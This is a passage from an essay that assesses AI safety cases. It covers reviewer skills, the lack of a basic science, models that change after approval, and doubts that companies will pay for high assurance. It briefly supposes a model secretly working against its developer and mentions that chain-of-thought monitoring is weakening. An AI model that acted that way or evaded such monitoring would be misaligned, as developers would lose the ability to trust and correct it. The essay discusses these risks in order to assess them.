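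Reviewers also need different skills from authors. Tim Kelly, another York safety engineer, warned that industries train people to write safety cases but neglect the people who must criticise them. Wilkinson suggests that British and Australian offshore regulators did better partly because they had higher status and pay than their American counterparts. A government reviewing AI safety cases would have to compete for staff with the companies it was reviewing.

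Haddon-Cave's advice to write safety cases in-house does not transfer easily to AI. He wanted the armed services to write them because their people flew the aircraft and could die if the argument was wrong. An AI company that writes its own safety case has knowledge that the outsiders who wrote the Nimrod's lacked, but it also makes and sells the product, so it needs an independent reviewer even more than the RAF did.

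### Too little science to supply the premises

Engineers who argue that reactor fuel will stay intact can draw on decades of work in physics and materials science. AI developers have no comparable theory of when a model's good behaviour in tests will continue once it is in use. Lucas Teixeira and colleagues, also quoted in *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases*, think the main obstacle to substantive AI safety cases is the lack of a mature basic science.

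The first proposals for AI safety cases acknowledged this. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and how well they would apply to very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three. One of the best arguments relies on a model writing out its reasoning where people can inspect it. UK AISI has since found that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

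Buhl and colleagues nevertheless thought that developers could already write rudimentary safety cases from their existing frameworks, though safety cases for future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs. *Safety Cases: A scalable approach to Frontier AI safety* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety cases can help developers demonstrate safety to decision-makers and meet the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary company promises. It also lists open questions about how to write and use them. According to Feakins and colleagues, these questions include which top-level goal to choose and which hazards to cover. While such basic questions remain open, safety cases can help organise research but cannot yet give every developer a standard way to reach a reliable verdict.

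Habli, Hawkins and colleagues reply differently, by basing the safety case on more than the model. They call their approach BIG, for balanced, integrated and grounded. It combines four arguments: that the use of the system is ethically acceptable, that the wider system controls its hazards, that any model trained for a specific task does that task safely, and that any general-purpose model has suitable safeguards.

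One of their examples is an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. A doctor can identify a harmful recommendation, such as giving a drug that raises blood pressure to a patient whose blood pressure is already high. Engineers can then penalise the model for such recommendations during training, and the hospital can add its own checks. The safety case connects the clinical hazard to the training and relies on established medical knowledge as well as the newer science of AI.

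This works best when somebody knows where the system will operate, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot describe every hospital, laboratory and office that will use it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues rightly note that a model can't produce a biological weapon without a person who has the intent and the resources. The developer can't control who has these, so it still has to show that its own safeguards are adequate.

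In criticism published in March 2026, Feakins and colleagues also want AI companies to borrow more from established engineering. In their example for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the developer recognises that it cannot remove all the dangerous material from its training data. It then trains the model on human feedback and adds "deliberative alignment", which teaches it to reason about safety rules before answering. Finally, a named person decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

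The sequence shows that the developer considered the hazard at each stage, which a single test before release would not, but it doesn't show how much danger remains, so the person who must accept the risk has little basis for deciding. Feakins and colleagues also acknowledge that if the possible harm is human extinction, even a negligible probability seems to make the risk infinite. They suggest using the British principle of reducing risk as low as reasonably practicable. But applying that principle means comparing the cost of a precaution with its benefit. If the harm counted as infinite, no precaution that reduced its probability could cost too much, so somebody would still have to decide how to value the harm.

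### Systems that change after approval

A safety case describes a system at a particular time. One common reason safety work fails, according to Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, is the assumption that systems stay the same throughout their lives. The Nimrod safety case did not account for decades of modifications and wear. An AI company can change its system much faster by retraining the model, connecting it to new tools or giving it more computing power for each answer.

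Some critics think a safety case encourages developers to stop looking for problems once they have approval. Feakins and colleagues respond to a paper by Bowen and colleagues that describes safety cases this way and concludes that "testing can stop" once a developer has confirmed a single compelling case. They correctly reply that British military rules require people to manage safety until they retire the equipment, but the Nimrod safety case shows that people do not always follow those rules.

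Engineers have developed ways to make safety cases easier to update. Modular safety cases divide an argument into parts, so that a change in one part need not require rewriting everything. Suppose six of the 40 claims in an AI safety case depend on the model having no internet access. If the developer adds a web browser, its staff know to re-examine those six claims and can disable the browser until they have new evidence. The misuse case by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues goes further by having a red team work throughout deployment and requiring the developer to respond when the estimated risk rises.

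Retraining is harder to isolate, because it can change a model's behaviour in ways that affect all 40 claims. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins also say it is still unclear whether industry will widely adopt modular safety cases. Buhl and colleagues left to future research the question of when and how AI developers should update a safety case. Until someone answers it, a developer needs a rule for which changes end its permission to use the system, or an approved safety case may no longer describe the model in use.

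### Little time and little willingness to pay

Greenblatt's most challenging objection is that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if extremely capable AI arrives within about four years. A comprehensive safety case would need to show that even the most capable state attackers could not steal the model, and that the model was not secretly working against its developer. Greenblatt doubts that companies can solve either problem in time, that they would slow down on their own if they failed, or that governments would act quickly enough to make them.

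He therefore worries about researchers who design tests for safety cases, because a good result would support a release while a bad one might not change anyone's plans. He would rather they looked for evidence of danger clear enough to persuade people who are not already worried. Buck Shlegeris, who also works on AI safety, similarly thinks researchers spend too much time on situations in which companies and governments are willing to make large sacrifices.

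Clymer is more optimistic about some risks. He thinks companies can already provide high assurance against the misuse of current models for chemical and biological weapons, because skilled testers have spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards. He does not expect high assurance against extinction from vastly superhuman AI for at least five years. But he thinks developers could become more than 90% confident through a chain of trust, in which people verify one AI system, that system helps build and verify a more capable one, and so on. If the chain had ten independent steps, each would have to be about 99% reliable for the whole chain to be 90% reliable.

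Even Clymer now considers risk reports a better basis for policy in the near term, because safety cases take more work and would restrict development more. Anthropic's conduct has partly confirmed Greenblatt's prediction. In February 2026, the company gave up its promise to hold back dangerous models regardless of what competitors did. That November, it paused releases of new advanced models, which shows that a company may still slow down, but the pause did not commit Anthropic to accept any particular standard of proof.

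The objection is strongest against voluntary safety cases. If a company will release its model regardless of what its safety case shows, improving the case changes little. Greenblatt's doubts about governments extend the objection to compulsory safety cases, but he is predicting how politics will go, and a law could change the incentives he describes. Such a law would not solve the technical problems. A company that could not rule out theft or sabotage would fail an honest high-assurance review, and the reviewer would need both the authority and the willingness to stop it.
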